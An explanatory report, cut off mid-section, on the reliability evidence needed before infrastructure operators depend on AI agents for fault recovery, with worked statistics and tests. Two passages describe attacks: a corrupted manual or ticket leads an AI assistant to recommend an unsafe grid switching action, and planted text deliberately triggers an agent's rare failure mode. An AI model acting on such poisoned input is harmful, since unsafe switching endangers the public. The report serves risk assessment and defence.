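# Evidence needed before relying on AI to restore critical infrastructure

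## What automated recovery does and when a system comes to depend on it

Automated recovery means detecting a fault in a network, isolating the faulty part and restoring service to everyone else without waiting for a person to decide. Power grids do this by switching lines, telecom networks by routing traffic around a cut cable, water systems by closing valves and starting standby pumps, and cloud platforms by moving work from failed machines to healthy ones. Most of this automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, but operators are starting to add learned models, including language models that can query databases and run commands. Whether anyone can show that such systems are reliable enough to depend on is an open question, and part of the difficulty is defining "depend".

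The *recovery layer* is the software, data, communications and authority that automated recovery uses to act on the infrastructure. The definition is broad because even a perfect switching program cannot restore service if its radio link is down. An *AI recovery agent* is a recovery layer, or part of one, whose decisions come from a learned model.

### One fault on one feeder

A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to customers in a district. Utilities call automated recovery on feeders FLISR, for fault location, isolation and service restoration. The engineer Alexander Apostolov works through the simplest version in *FLISR Applications for the Protection of Distribution Systems*. Feeders A and B meet end to end. Feeder A has two reclosers (circuit breakers that can trip and close again by themselves), with R1 near the substation and R2 further out. A third recloser, R3,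 is normally open and separates the far end of A from B. Suppose a tree brings down the line between R1 and R2.

1. Fault current surges through R1, which trips. Many faults clear by themselves, so R1 closes again to check, typically two to four times. This fault persists and R1 locks open. Everyone beyond it is dark.
2. R3 measures a sustained loss of voltage on A's side. After a delay longer than R1's whole cycle of attempts, at least half a minute in the example, R3 closes.
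3. Power from feeder B now runs backwards along A, through R2 and into the fault. R2 registers the fault current, trips and locks open, which leaves the damaged stretch between two open switches.
4. Customers between R2 and R3 have power again, from B. Customers on the damaged stretch wait for a crew.

The time delays coordinated the devices, which sent each other no messages and had no program to locate the fault. The scheme has two drawbacks. R3 closes onto a live fault for a fraction of a second, and nothing checks whether feeder B can supply the extra customers.

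With communications, the reclosers no longer close blind. They exchange readings, and R3 closes only after both ends of the damaged stretch have confirmed that they are open. Apostolov puts restoration at under 200 milliseconds in modern deployments. A central scheme is slower, at 10 to 60 seconds or more, because control-room software collects the reports, calculates the power flow along each possible route, and picks one that respects line ratings and voltage limits. Oracle's product manual, *Fault Location, Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)*, describes a program of this kind. It starts from a lockout signal, uses fault indicators along the feeder to find the damaged section, and then calculates power flow from the loads before the trip. The real load can be a good deal higher after a long outage, because heaters and refrigerators all start together. Apostolov lists overload from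 inaccurate load estimates among the risks of central schemes, along with the central server as a single point of failure.

None of these schemes needs AI. A learned model could enter at every step, though, and the table sets out where.

| Step | Fixed rules | Optimisation software | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Trip when current passes a threshold | Little role | Flag a high-resistance fault whose current stays under the threshold |
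| Location | Infer the section from which devices registered fault current | Match measurements against a network model | Estimate the section when indicators are missing or contradict each other |
| Isolation | Open the nearest switch on each side | Find the smallest section that meets the constraints | Propose switches when the recorded network map looks wrong |
| Rerouting | Close one preset switch | Compare routes by power flow | Forecast the load on each route and rank the plans |
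| Restoration | Close after a fixed delay | Order the steps to stay within limits | Read crew notes and logs for reasons to hold off |

In most rows, a rule or a solver already does the main part of the job. The learned model is useful when inputs are messy (missing sensors, stale maps, free text), but that is also when an operator has the least information to check its answer.

### Four levels of authority

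How much an error matters depends on what the software may do with its conclusion. Four levels are worth keeping apart:

- *Advise.* The software produces a diagnosis or a plan, and a person carries it out. *Shadow operation* is weaker still: the system runs on live data and engineers record its decisions, but nobody acts on them.
- *Act after approval.* The software prepares the commands and sends them once a person agrees.
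- *Act within limits.* The software acts without asking, inside bounds that people set beforehand. A *run-time guard*, a simpler and separately checked component that blocks or replaces unsafe commands during operation, can enforce those bounds.
- *Act alone.* The software may issue any command that the equipment accepts, and people find out afterwards.

R3 in the example can only close after a delay and trip again on a fault. Utilities tend to call schemes this limited "fully automated", which can mislead. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) reviewed conventional automation at five utilities. Three ran restoration fully automatically, and a fourth moved to full automation during its project. Only CenterPoint Energy in Houston required an operator to validate each action.

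Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, classify automation by the human's role. A person may set goals and limits, approve each action, supervise with the power to interrupt, or take no routine part. They advise mandatory approval for AI in service restoration, because errors may do major harm, and reserve full automation for jobs such as millisecond load balancing, where people are too slow. Taken literally, this advice conflicts with more than a decade of utility practice. The two are probably compatible, because engineers can list every error a fixed rule on a two-feeder loop might make, but they can't do the same for a learned model that chooses among hundreds of switches.

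An AI system with little formal authority can still have a large effect. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's science agency CSIRO, describes a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant reads manuals, incident tickets and network notes. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. A tired operator, short of time and information, accepts it because it appears to follow procedure. Although the assistant's formal role is only to advise, its authority in practice is close to that of a system that acts.

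### Using automation and depending on it

A utility *uses* automated recovery when the automation restores service faster than the staff would and the staff could still do the job. It *depends* on automated recovery once it has cut staffing, spare capacity or manual procedures because the automation exists. This dependence is separate from how much authority the automation has to act on its own. A utility can let its reclosers act without approval and still employ crews who know how to switch the feeder by hand. Even if the software only gives advice, a utility depends on it entirely if nobody left in the control room can work out a switching plan unaided.

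One way to test whether a utility depends on automated recovery is to ask how long the *fallback* would take if the recovery layer were unavailable tonight. The fallback is the manual or simpler automatic means of restoring service when the recovery layer is unavailable or wrong. A utility that can answer, even if the answer is hours, uses automation without depending on it. Dependence can develop through decisions that each look sensible, such as not replacing a retired switching engineer, letting neighbouring feeders run closer to their ratings, or no longer updating the paper diagrams.

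It can also arrive before the automation works. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a RAND commentary, warns that training pipelines could collapse if employers merely assume that permanent automation is close. Price's example is COBOL, an old programming language that schools stopped teaching widely while government systems still ran on it. When 24 million American workers lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. The case involves neither AI nor automated recovery. It carries over because the scarce thing was trained people, and a control room takes years to train an operator whatever the reason for the gap. (People who stay on but seldom practise may lose skill as well, which is a separate problem.)

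### Why recovery is harder to trust than routine control

Software that regulates voltage acts all day, so a bad setting soon shows up. Recovery software acts less often, so its owners have much less evidence of how well it works. A *demand* is an occasion when the recovery layer needs to act, and the *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that it then fails. The projects in the Department of Energy's review reported a total of 266 restoration operations in a year, with trees and vegetation the most common cause. The most important demands, such as those caused by a storm that wrecks half a region, are much rarer, and showing a low pfd takes more successes than most people would expect.

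The conditions are also abnormal by definition. Any reliability claim covers a stated set of conditions, called its *operating envelope*, and a serious outage may well begin when conditions leave that envelope. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems cope with variation represented in their training data but struggle with real surprises, when they may fail to act, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. They draw this argument from research on crises and accidents rather than from an experiment. It probably applies more to a narrow controller trained on past outages than to a language model that can reason about an unfamiliar situation. But engineers cannot collect test results for either one from events nobody has foreseen.

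The recovery layer itself can also be damaged. The utilities in the Department of Energy's review found that their communication networks needed to be more resilient than the power lines, because the networks had to control switches while lines were down. Thapa and colleagues define trustworthiness for a whole workflow, which must stay bounded, observable, auditable and recoverable even with degraded telemetry, missing information and emergency time pressure. A model that scores well on complete data has met only part of that standard.

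Finally, a wrong action can enlarge the outage. If R3 closes when feeder B is already near its limit, B's own breaker may trip on the overload, leaving two feeders dark instead of one. That is a small *cascade*, a failure that causes further failures in parts that were sound. A *metastable failure* is an overload that sustains itself after its original trigger has gone. For example, a brief fault in a cloud service may clear, but the service stays down because its customers' programs keep resending so many requests. In a *common-cause failure*, several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason, such as the same faulty update at every substation. AI adds to the possible shared reasons. Thapa and colleagues point out that otherwise unconnected organisations may rely on the same model weights, data sources or cloud provider.

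### The argument from speed

The case for automation is still strong, mainly because it is faster. Stopping a cascade on a power grid can require action within milliseconds, which leaves no time for approval. Feeders allow more time, but speed still matters. The Department of Energy puts automated restoration at under one minute and operator-validated restoration at five minutes or more. Automated switching cut the number of interrupted customers by about 55%, compared with 35% for manually validated switching. This comparison somewhat overstates automation's advantage, because it counts only interruptions longer than five minutes, which is about how long validation takes. Measured in customer-minutes, the reductions were closer, at 53% and 47%. The gap would presumably widen again in a storm, because one control room can validate only a limited number of switching plans at once.

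AI-enabled attacks are a second reason to act quickly. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that in August 2026 American agencies warned of a campaign against the Siemens industrial controllers that run pumps and other processes in energy, water and agriculture. The attackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice of 5 December, says AI-enabled campaigns have targeted several infrastructure sectors since at least October ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Because these attacks move much faster than human ones, the bureau advises organisations to automate core containment, so that software revokes stolen credentials and isolates affected systems at once and staff review the event afterwards.

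This is a clear official endorsement of acting before asking, but it covers only containment, the isolating half of recovery, and does not extend to switching things back on. The same notice also restricts automation by requiring that any internal system that reads untrusted outside information be unable to change system settings without human validation. That rule applies to a language-model recovery agent that reads customer tickets or vendor bulletins.

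The attacks also do not cause most service outages so far. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, some on infrastructure operators, but that officials attributed most of the autumn's widespread technology outages to technical faults. The activity in the FBI notice consists largely of probing login systems, trying passwords and stealing data, rather than physical actions such as opening breakers. This may change. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026 based on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, concludes that attackers are already targeting industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can keep up, and calls for AI-enabled defences in response.

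### The Carnegie paper's diagnosis

Two days before the FBI notice, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a paper on a different concern. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI is becoming integral to the core functions of American infrastructure faster than anyone is learning to safeguard against the risks. It compares this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet; they have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The paper predicts higher stakes this time, because if an AI-enabled control system failed at an electric or water utility, "the power might go out and pipes run ...".

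Pendleton and colleagues observe that AI depends on electricity, water, data centres and telecom links, while the operators of those services increasingly depend on AI. An outage may therefore cut off an AI recovery agent in a distant data centre from the systems it is supposed to restore. They also expect AI to gradually displace human labour, moving a country from using AI to depending on it and leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. They think little time remains for inexpensive remedies, because changing course will become difficult and very expensive once the technology is embedded.

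Thapa and colleagues similarly write that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than assurance practices are maturing. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, says much the same of security monitoring in industrial plants, though Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial security. These are informed judgements about a trend that covers everything from maintenance forecasts to control, and they do not establish that utilities are already handing restoration to learned models. They are also compatible with the argument from speed, which supports using fast automation but does not address whether to dismantle the fallback. On the Carnegie view, adherence to established standards of resilience is missing. In older safety-critical industries, such adherence often takes the form of a *safety case*, a written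 argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### What operators run in 2026

Conventional automated recovery, which does not use AI, is in routine use. The utility National Grid reports that 20% of its Massachusetts customers are on feeders with a central system that reroutes power autonomously (programme note for the DISTRIBUTECH conference talk *National Grid's implementation of fault location isolation & service restoration (FLISR)*, 2025). According to Apostolov, newer hybrids have reached trials on the Irish grid. In these systems, small computers at the switches act by local rules, not AI, whenever the link to the control room fails.

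Infrastructure operators also use AI, but mostly for tasks other than recovery. A 2024 workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that operators had used AI for prediction and anomaly detection for many years, while generative models and agents were new. It urged caution about using the newer tools in mission-critical tasks. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* (2026) lists current uses ranging from dashboards for control systems to real-time load management and, recently, multi-agent tools that support decisions. The US Department of Energy uses AI to look for grid vulnerabilities and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Both uses are analysis rather than control of equipment. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast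 as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the department's Genesis Mission is also funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, though this funding does not show that operators rely on the tools.

None of these accounts describes a learned model with authority to re-energise a power line by itself. Product names don't reliably show whether a system uses a learned model or acts without human approval. CenterPoint called its scheme a "Self-Healing Grid" in 2014, when an operator still had to validate every action. Duke Energy's "Self-Healing Teams" were groups of reclosers and switches under conventional control software.

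## How many successful recoveries a reliability claim requires

An operator deciding whether to depend on automated recovery will probably look first at its record. Fifty faults handled without a mistake are some evidence of reliability, and a short calculation shows how much. The calculation uses only the number of successes and failures, so it applies equally to a fixed switching rule and an AI recovery agent.

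### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a recovery layer has a true pfd of p, and suppose demands are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of success on a single demand is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want to claim a pfd below p with confidence C need a run so long that a system no better than p would rarely produce it:

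(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives the number of successes:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, a claim of p = 0.01 needs 299 successes and a claim of p = 0.001 needs 2,995. For small p, the number needed is close to 3/p. At 99% confidence, the same two claims need 459 and 4,603 successes.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95% confidence, in the classical sense, means that software worse than the claimed bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the pfd has a 95% probability of being below the bound. That claim would need a starting belief about the system as well as the test results.

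A utility whose recovery layer handles all of its 400 line faults a year would reach 299 demands in about nine months and 2,995 in about seven and a half years. The first claim is achievable but weak, since a pfd of 0.01 would still allow four failed recoveries a year. A regional operator with 12 major events a year would need about 25 years to reach the first figure and about 250 years to reach the second.

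Thirty successes with no failures, which a vendor might well present as a successful pilot, only bound the probability of failure on demand below about 9.5%. The 266 restoration operations that the Department of Energy counted across its five utilities would bound it below about 1.1% if all 266 had succeeded and the utilities had all run the same system, but they ran different systems.

A good system can also fail this test. A system with a true pfd of 0.0005, half the claimed limit of 0.001, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 demands without a failure. To have about a three-in-four chance of passing, a system needs a true pfd of roughly a tenth of the claimed limit.

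Engineers can plan for this by allowing one failure. The chance of at most one failure in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and setting it to 5% gives 473 demands for p = 0.01 and about 4,740 for p = 0.001. The utility would need 14 months for the first target and nearly 12 years for the second, while the regional operator would need 39 years and nearly 400. These numbers hold only if the engineers chose the plan in advance. An operator that starts on the plan that requires 299 demands without a failure, sees a failure at demand 250 and then extends the trial has two chances to pass, so its real confidence is somewhat below 95%.

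### The limits that two papers found in 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA worked through this arithmetic for conventional flight software. A typical requirement was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy of the software would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies in parallel.

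Finding bugs, fixing them and extrapolating the improvement can still take too long to establish the required reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers had removed bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth. If the fitted trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the flight requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

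Reliability may be easier to test in a recovery layer than in a flight computer, because a flight computer processes ten or more inputs a second, whereas a recovery layer may wait a day or a month for its next demand. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and testers can run each trial in a tenth of a second, they could verify even the 10⁻⁹ requirement in 16 days. They doubted that many real systems would qualify, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody must also judge whether each answer was right. Testing for a pfd of 0.001 still looks feasible. An AI recovery agent that spends ten minutes on each simulated fault would complete 2,995 in three weeks on one machine, although this doesn't establish how well simulated demands represent real ones.

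Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came at the problem from the other side and asked what an observer should predict after a long run without failure. They modelled an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate. After a failure-free period t₀, the probability of surviving a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has about even odds of running for another year, and one that has run for ten years has about even odds of another ten. The equivalent formula for separate demands starts from the assumption that every pfd between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n successes, it gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m demands all succeed. The utility with 299 successes therefore has only about a 43% chance of recovering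 from all 400 faults in the next year. After 2,995 successes, the chance is 88%.

These predictions are pessimistic because the observer starts with no knowledge of the system. Someone with good reasons to trust it should predict higher reliability. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that if the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours and only a thousand hours of testing are feasible, the observer essentially has to believe before testing begins that the system meets the goal.

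They also examined where such a belief could come from. Suppose a development method has produced n products that all met their reliability targets. Starting from ignorance again, the chance that the next product will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes out of five, that chance is 86%, so the next product still has a one-in-seven chance of missing its target. The researchers thought even this was optimistic, because the calculation treats all the products as alike and few methods had any measured record of success.

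In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the lowest pfd that can be verified depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. They were correcting some readers of the 1993 paper, who thought it had set a fixed limit, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They added that fast computers had since made very large simulated tests practical. With that many tests, the main doubt shifts from the number of trials to the quality of the test equipment and of the *oracle*, the means by which testers decide whether an output was correct.

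### Safety integrity levels, for scale

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). An annex lists how many failure-free demands would support each level. Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce the figures in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The last two columns of the table below convert them into years for the two operators.

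| Level | Band of pfd | Failure-free demands at 95% | At 400 demands a year | At 12 demands a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 300 | 9 months | 25 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 3,000 | 7.5 years | 250 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 30,000 | 75 years | 2,500 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 300,000 | 750 years | 25,000 years |

The counts correspond to the strictest failure probability in each band, and the annex is advisory. The standard is meant for safety functions such as emergency shutdown, so its levels are only a reference point for service restoration. The two example claims, 0.01 and 0.001, are the strictest values in the two lowest levels. The protection system of the British nuclear plant Sizewell B had to meet a much stricter requirement, a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁷.

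A product can carry a SIL label without having survived the number of demands in the table, because developers also work towards a level by following the practices that the standard recommends for it. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of the standard had still not agreed on what reliability those practices allow anyone to claim.

### What prior evidence can add

The regional operator cannot wait 250 years, so it must use evidence from outside its own record. Bayesian inference includes that evidence in a *prior*, a set of beliefs about the pfd before the trial, and updates the prior with each result. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible pfd, but nobody has evidence that detailed. An assessor who fills the gaps with a convenient curve may build in unsupported confidence.

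Conservative Bayesian inference requires less from the assessor, who states only what the evidence can justify, for example "I am 75% confident that the pfd is no worse than 0.0001". Many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim and reports that figure.

For a run of n successes, the worst case has a simple form. Write θ for the initial confidence that the system meets an engineering goal ε, and p for the weaker bound that the operator wants to claim. The most pessimistic assessor consistent with the evidence supposes that if the system met its goal, it only just did so, with a pfd of exactly ε. If it missed, the pfd lies barely above p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Confidence in the claim is then

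θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table applies this formula to the two example claims, using a goal ten times stricter than each claim and a final confidence of 95%.

| Starting point | Successes to claim 0.01 | Successes to claim 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure rule, no prior | 299 | 2,995 |
| 50% confident that the goal is met | 326 | 3,270 |
| 75% confident | 204 | 2,050 |
| 90% confident | 83 | 830 |

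With 90% initial confidence, the regional operator could support a pfd below 0.01 in about seven years instead of 25. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) draws a similar conclusion for self-driving vehicles: where confidence is already fairly high, the method may reduce the remaining testing to a feasible amount. With 50% initial confidence, the prior does not help, and the cautious method requires slightly more successes than the plain rule.

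The claim then depends on whether anyone can justify the 90%. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for development methods, that would require a record of eight earlier products, each shown to have reached a pfd of 0.001 or better. Other sources of prior confidence include formal analysis of the code and long operation of the same software elsewhere. For neural networks, *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes using mathematical bounds on how far a network's error on new data can exceed its error in training. This may work for a small model that a utility trained on its own fault records. A utility that rents a general-purpose language model usually can't see the training data, so it has little to put into such a calculation.

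### When more successes stop helping

Everything so far has assumed that demands are independent. Salako and Zhao accept that this can be reasonable when demands are rare and both the software and its surroundings return to a normal state between them. Recovery sometimes meets these conditions, but storm faults don't, because dozens arrive within hours on a network that is already damaged.

Correlated failures can make a reliability estimate far too optimistic. Suppose an AI recovery agent misreads the network map whenever one particular substation is out for maintenance, which happens for two weeks every five years. It fails on every fault in those two weeks and on none at any other time, so its long-run pfd is about 0.8%. The utility with 400 faults a year could easily record four clean years, or 1,600 successes, and the zero-failure rule would then let it claim a pfd below 0.2%.

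Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose outcomes may be correlated. Their model has two unknowns, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the chance that one failure directly follows another. When that chance is high, outcomes come in long runs. In the extreme case, the system either passes every test in a trial or fails every one, so a thousand successes provide no more information than the first.

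The assessor states how strongly they suspect that test outcomes cluster, and even a small suspicion greatly weakens the reliability claim they can make. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests were independent can claim, at 99% confidence, that the failure probability is below 0.005%. If the assessor sees even about a third of one per cent chance that outcomes cluster, the lowest bound they can claim is 10%.

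This leads to their most surprising result, that testing can be futile. Consider an assessor who believes the software might contain no faults at all, which is plausible for a very simple protection device. Successes raise the assessor's confidence only up to a limit set by their initial beliefs. If the assessor is 70% sure that the device has no faults and gives clustering a 5% probability, the limit is about 93%, and no number of successes will raise confidence to 95%. The problem is worse for software built on machine learning, which Salako and Zhao do not think anyone can expect to be free of faults. Confidence then rises and later falls as successes accumulate. Even a very good system would probably have failed once in a long enough run, so a cautious assessor who sees no failures gives more and more weight to other explanations, such as test cases that were all easy or an oracle that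 missed the failures.

Continued success can reduce trust in a system because the result describes the lowest confidence that the evidence permits. The remedy is to gather a different kind of evidence. An operator could check whether its past faults covered the difficult configurations, or have engineers re-examine a sample of recorded successes. A few scattered failures also help, because a system that fails and then succeeds again can't be the all-or-nothing kind, but they make further testing necessary.

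### After a failure

If a system fails during a trial and the fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing than to start again from zero, even though restarting is the natural response and seems strict. Littlewood and David Wright showed this in 1997, and Salako and Muhammad (2025) draw on their work in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

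Their example is a claim that the next 46 demands will all succeed with about 99% probability. For the regional operator, 46 demands is nearly four years of major events. An assessor who starts by treating every probability of failure on demand as equally likely needs 4,602 successes and no failures to support the claim. With one failure in the record, the total rises to 9,229. If that failure came on the hundredth demand and the operator restarted its count afterward, it would finish at about 4,700 demands, roughly half as many.

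The 2025 paper extends the conservative method to this kind of prediction, including cases with failures. The assessor specifies only the probabilities that the pfd is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, or above 10⁻⁴. These probabilities agree with the even-handed prior, yet the required number of demands without failure rises from 4,602 to 46,861. Most of the difference therefore comes from the shape of the first assessor's prior curve, a shape the assessor had no evidence for. The requirement rises to 52,320 demands with one failure and 245,460 with nine.

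A single failure can also make the claim permanently impossible to support. In this example, that happens if the middle range extends above a pfd of about 0.0002, because the worst case can then include a pfd too high to support the claim, and no later run of successes can rule it out. Before a trial, an operator should work out whether its prior evidence is specific enough that the claim could still be supported after one failure. Otherwise it may spend years collecting data that cannot show whether the claim is true.

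### Four assumptions that AI strains

Daniels and Tudor argue that the whole approach makes unwarranted assumptions even for ordinary software. Among their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without error and failed the next day. They conclude that many statistical models of software reliability do not deserve confidence. They are right that the pfd of real software is seldom constant, but this mostly means the required numbers are too low, and an operator with no numbers still has to decide whether to rely on the system. Butler and Finelli had already noted that a failure probability that changes over time would require more testing.

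AI makes some of these problems worse, and updates do the most damage. A reliability figure applies only to the exact version tested, and an AI agent's version includes more than its model. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) also count changes to prompts, policies, tools and workflows, and want engineers to retest whatever a change affects. Suppose a vendor replaces the model every six months and the operator discards the old evidence each time. The utility with 400 faults a year collects 200 demands per version, which at best bound the pfd at about 1.5%. The regional operator collects six, which at best bound it at about 39%.

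Discarding all evidence from earlier versions is probably too strict. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, list methods that carry old evidence forward when the assessor can justify believing that the new version is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) develops a framework of this kind for self-driving vehicles. For a new AI model, the assessor would need separate support for that belief. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that agents' reliability has improved more slowly than their accuracy, so a higher benchmark score does not establish that the new model is at least as dependable on one utility's feeders.

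Another listed method is to release the new version in stages and predict its reliability only for the near future. By the formula for separate demands, a version with 200 successes has about a 50% chance of handling the next 200 without failure, but a 91% chance of handling the next 20. An operator could let the new version act on a few feeders first and add more as its record grows.

Grid conditions also change as new solar panels alter the direction of power flow and crews rebuild lines. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another. This limits the value of pooling records. A hundred regional operators using the same agent would together see 1,200 major events a year and reach 2,995 in two and a half years, but the pooled figure would be an average over a hundred different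 networks, and the agent might be much less reliable on any one of them.

Field records of AI systems also show events clustering more than they would if they were independent. Pan and colleagues re-analysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when self-driving test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. For two of the four companies, monthly counts varied two to three times as much as they would for independent events. Waymo's cars seemed to be improving under the standard analysis, but once the researchers allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

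A probability of failure on demand (pfd) is an average over demands that arrive by chance, so it does not apply when an attacker chooses them. If an agent mishandles one situation in 10,000, its pfd is 0.0001, but an attacker who discovers that situation can create it on purpose, and the agent will then fail nearly every time. If the agent reads documents or remembers past incidents, planted text may be enough to create it. No number of ordinary successes can bound this risk. A reliability claim should therefore exclude deliberate attack from its operating envelope, and other measures should address it, though this exclusion is uncomfortable given the campaigns of autumn 2026.

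People can disagree about whether an AI recovery agent has failed. A relay has clearly failed if it doesn't trip when it should, but an agent might restore power to a district and overload a neighbouring line in the process. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure communication networks, calls this kind of result a "dangerous success" and counts it separately from a clean one. Its standard is a probability of collateral damage of about 10⁻⁵, in line with the reliability that telecom carriers expect, and it reports that no current system comes near this. Verifying that figure by the zero-failure rule would take about 300,000 clean runs.

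Cases that the agent hands over to a person are even harder to classify. Pan and colleagues would count a handover as a success when the agent recognises that its information is inadequate. That seems right for a utility that keeps experienced staff on shift, but a utility that no longer has that fallback should record a failure, because its customers remain without power. Pan and colleagues would also count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure, which a utility could not detect from a log of restored feeders.

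Sometimes nobody can tell what the right action was. Salako and Muhammad note that when a car's safety monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. An agent that isolates a healthy section of line leaves the same ambiguity, and engineers have to work out what would have happened if it had not acted. Salako and Muhammad also found that records which lump needless interventions together with missed ones can produce dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. An operator should therefore define failure, and decide what detail its logs must include, before the first demand it intends to count.

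### Human operators and the same standard

Requiring 2,995 flawless restorations from a machine may be unfair, since newly qualified switching engineers don't have to meet that standard. Customers care whether the new arrangement does better than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about robotic surgery in 1993, arguing that where the human work is itself quite prone to failure, a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. If a regional operator's logs showed that its staff mishandle one major restoration in twenty, the automation would only have to beat a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.05. Demonstrating that would take 59 flawless restorations, or about five years.

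Matching human performance is not always a low bar, however. In their example on self-driving cars, Salako and Zhao set the target at the safety of the average American driver, about one fatal event per hundred million miles. Under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that level of safety would take some 300 million miles without a fatality. Each operator would have to find out from its own records where skilled restoration falls between surgery and driving, using the same definition of failure for its staff and the software. It would also have to compare them on faults of similar difficulty, because if the software takes the routine faults and passes the difficult ones to the staff, the staff will look worse than they are.

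Supervisors also have more evidence about a new trainee engineer than about a new model, because they have watched thousands of earlier trainees reason in similar ways. The trainee also begins with limited authority and under supervision. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an AI agent's duties as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its permissions as if it were untrusted software.

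The strongest reason to hold AI to a higher standard than human operators is common-cause failure. An engineer's mistake about load limits affects one control room, and colleagues on the next shift may well not share it, whereas a model's error is present at every utility that runs the model. If a group of different people and a set of copies of one model had equal pfds, they would produce the same number of failed recoveries over the years. But the copies would be far more likely to fail at the same time, when neighbouring operators have no spare crews or power to lend.

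## Tests of AI operators on simulated grids and cloud systems

An operator that sees 12 major events a year can run thousands of them on a simulator within weeks. Researchers have tested grid controllers this way since 2019 and have more recently done the same for agents that repair cloud services. Most of the tests follow four steps:

1. Engineers start a healthy system. For a grid, this is a set of equations that calculates power flows and voltages. For a cloud service, it is usually real software on a test cluster, with artificial traffic.
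2. They inject a fault, which means breaking something on purpose, for example by disconnecting a line or entering a wrong setting.
3. The agent reads alarms and measurements and issues commands until it declares the job done or runs out of time.
4. A scoring program checks how much service came back, how long that took and what else the agent damaged.

Designers differ most on the fourth step, and many disagreements about how good these agents are result from different definitions of a repair.

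### Keeping a simulated grid running

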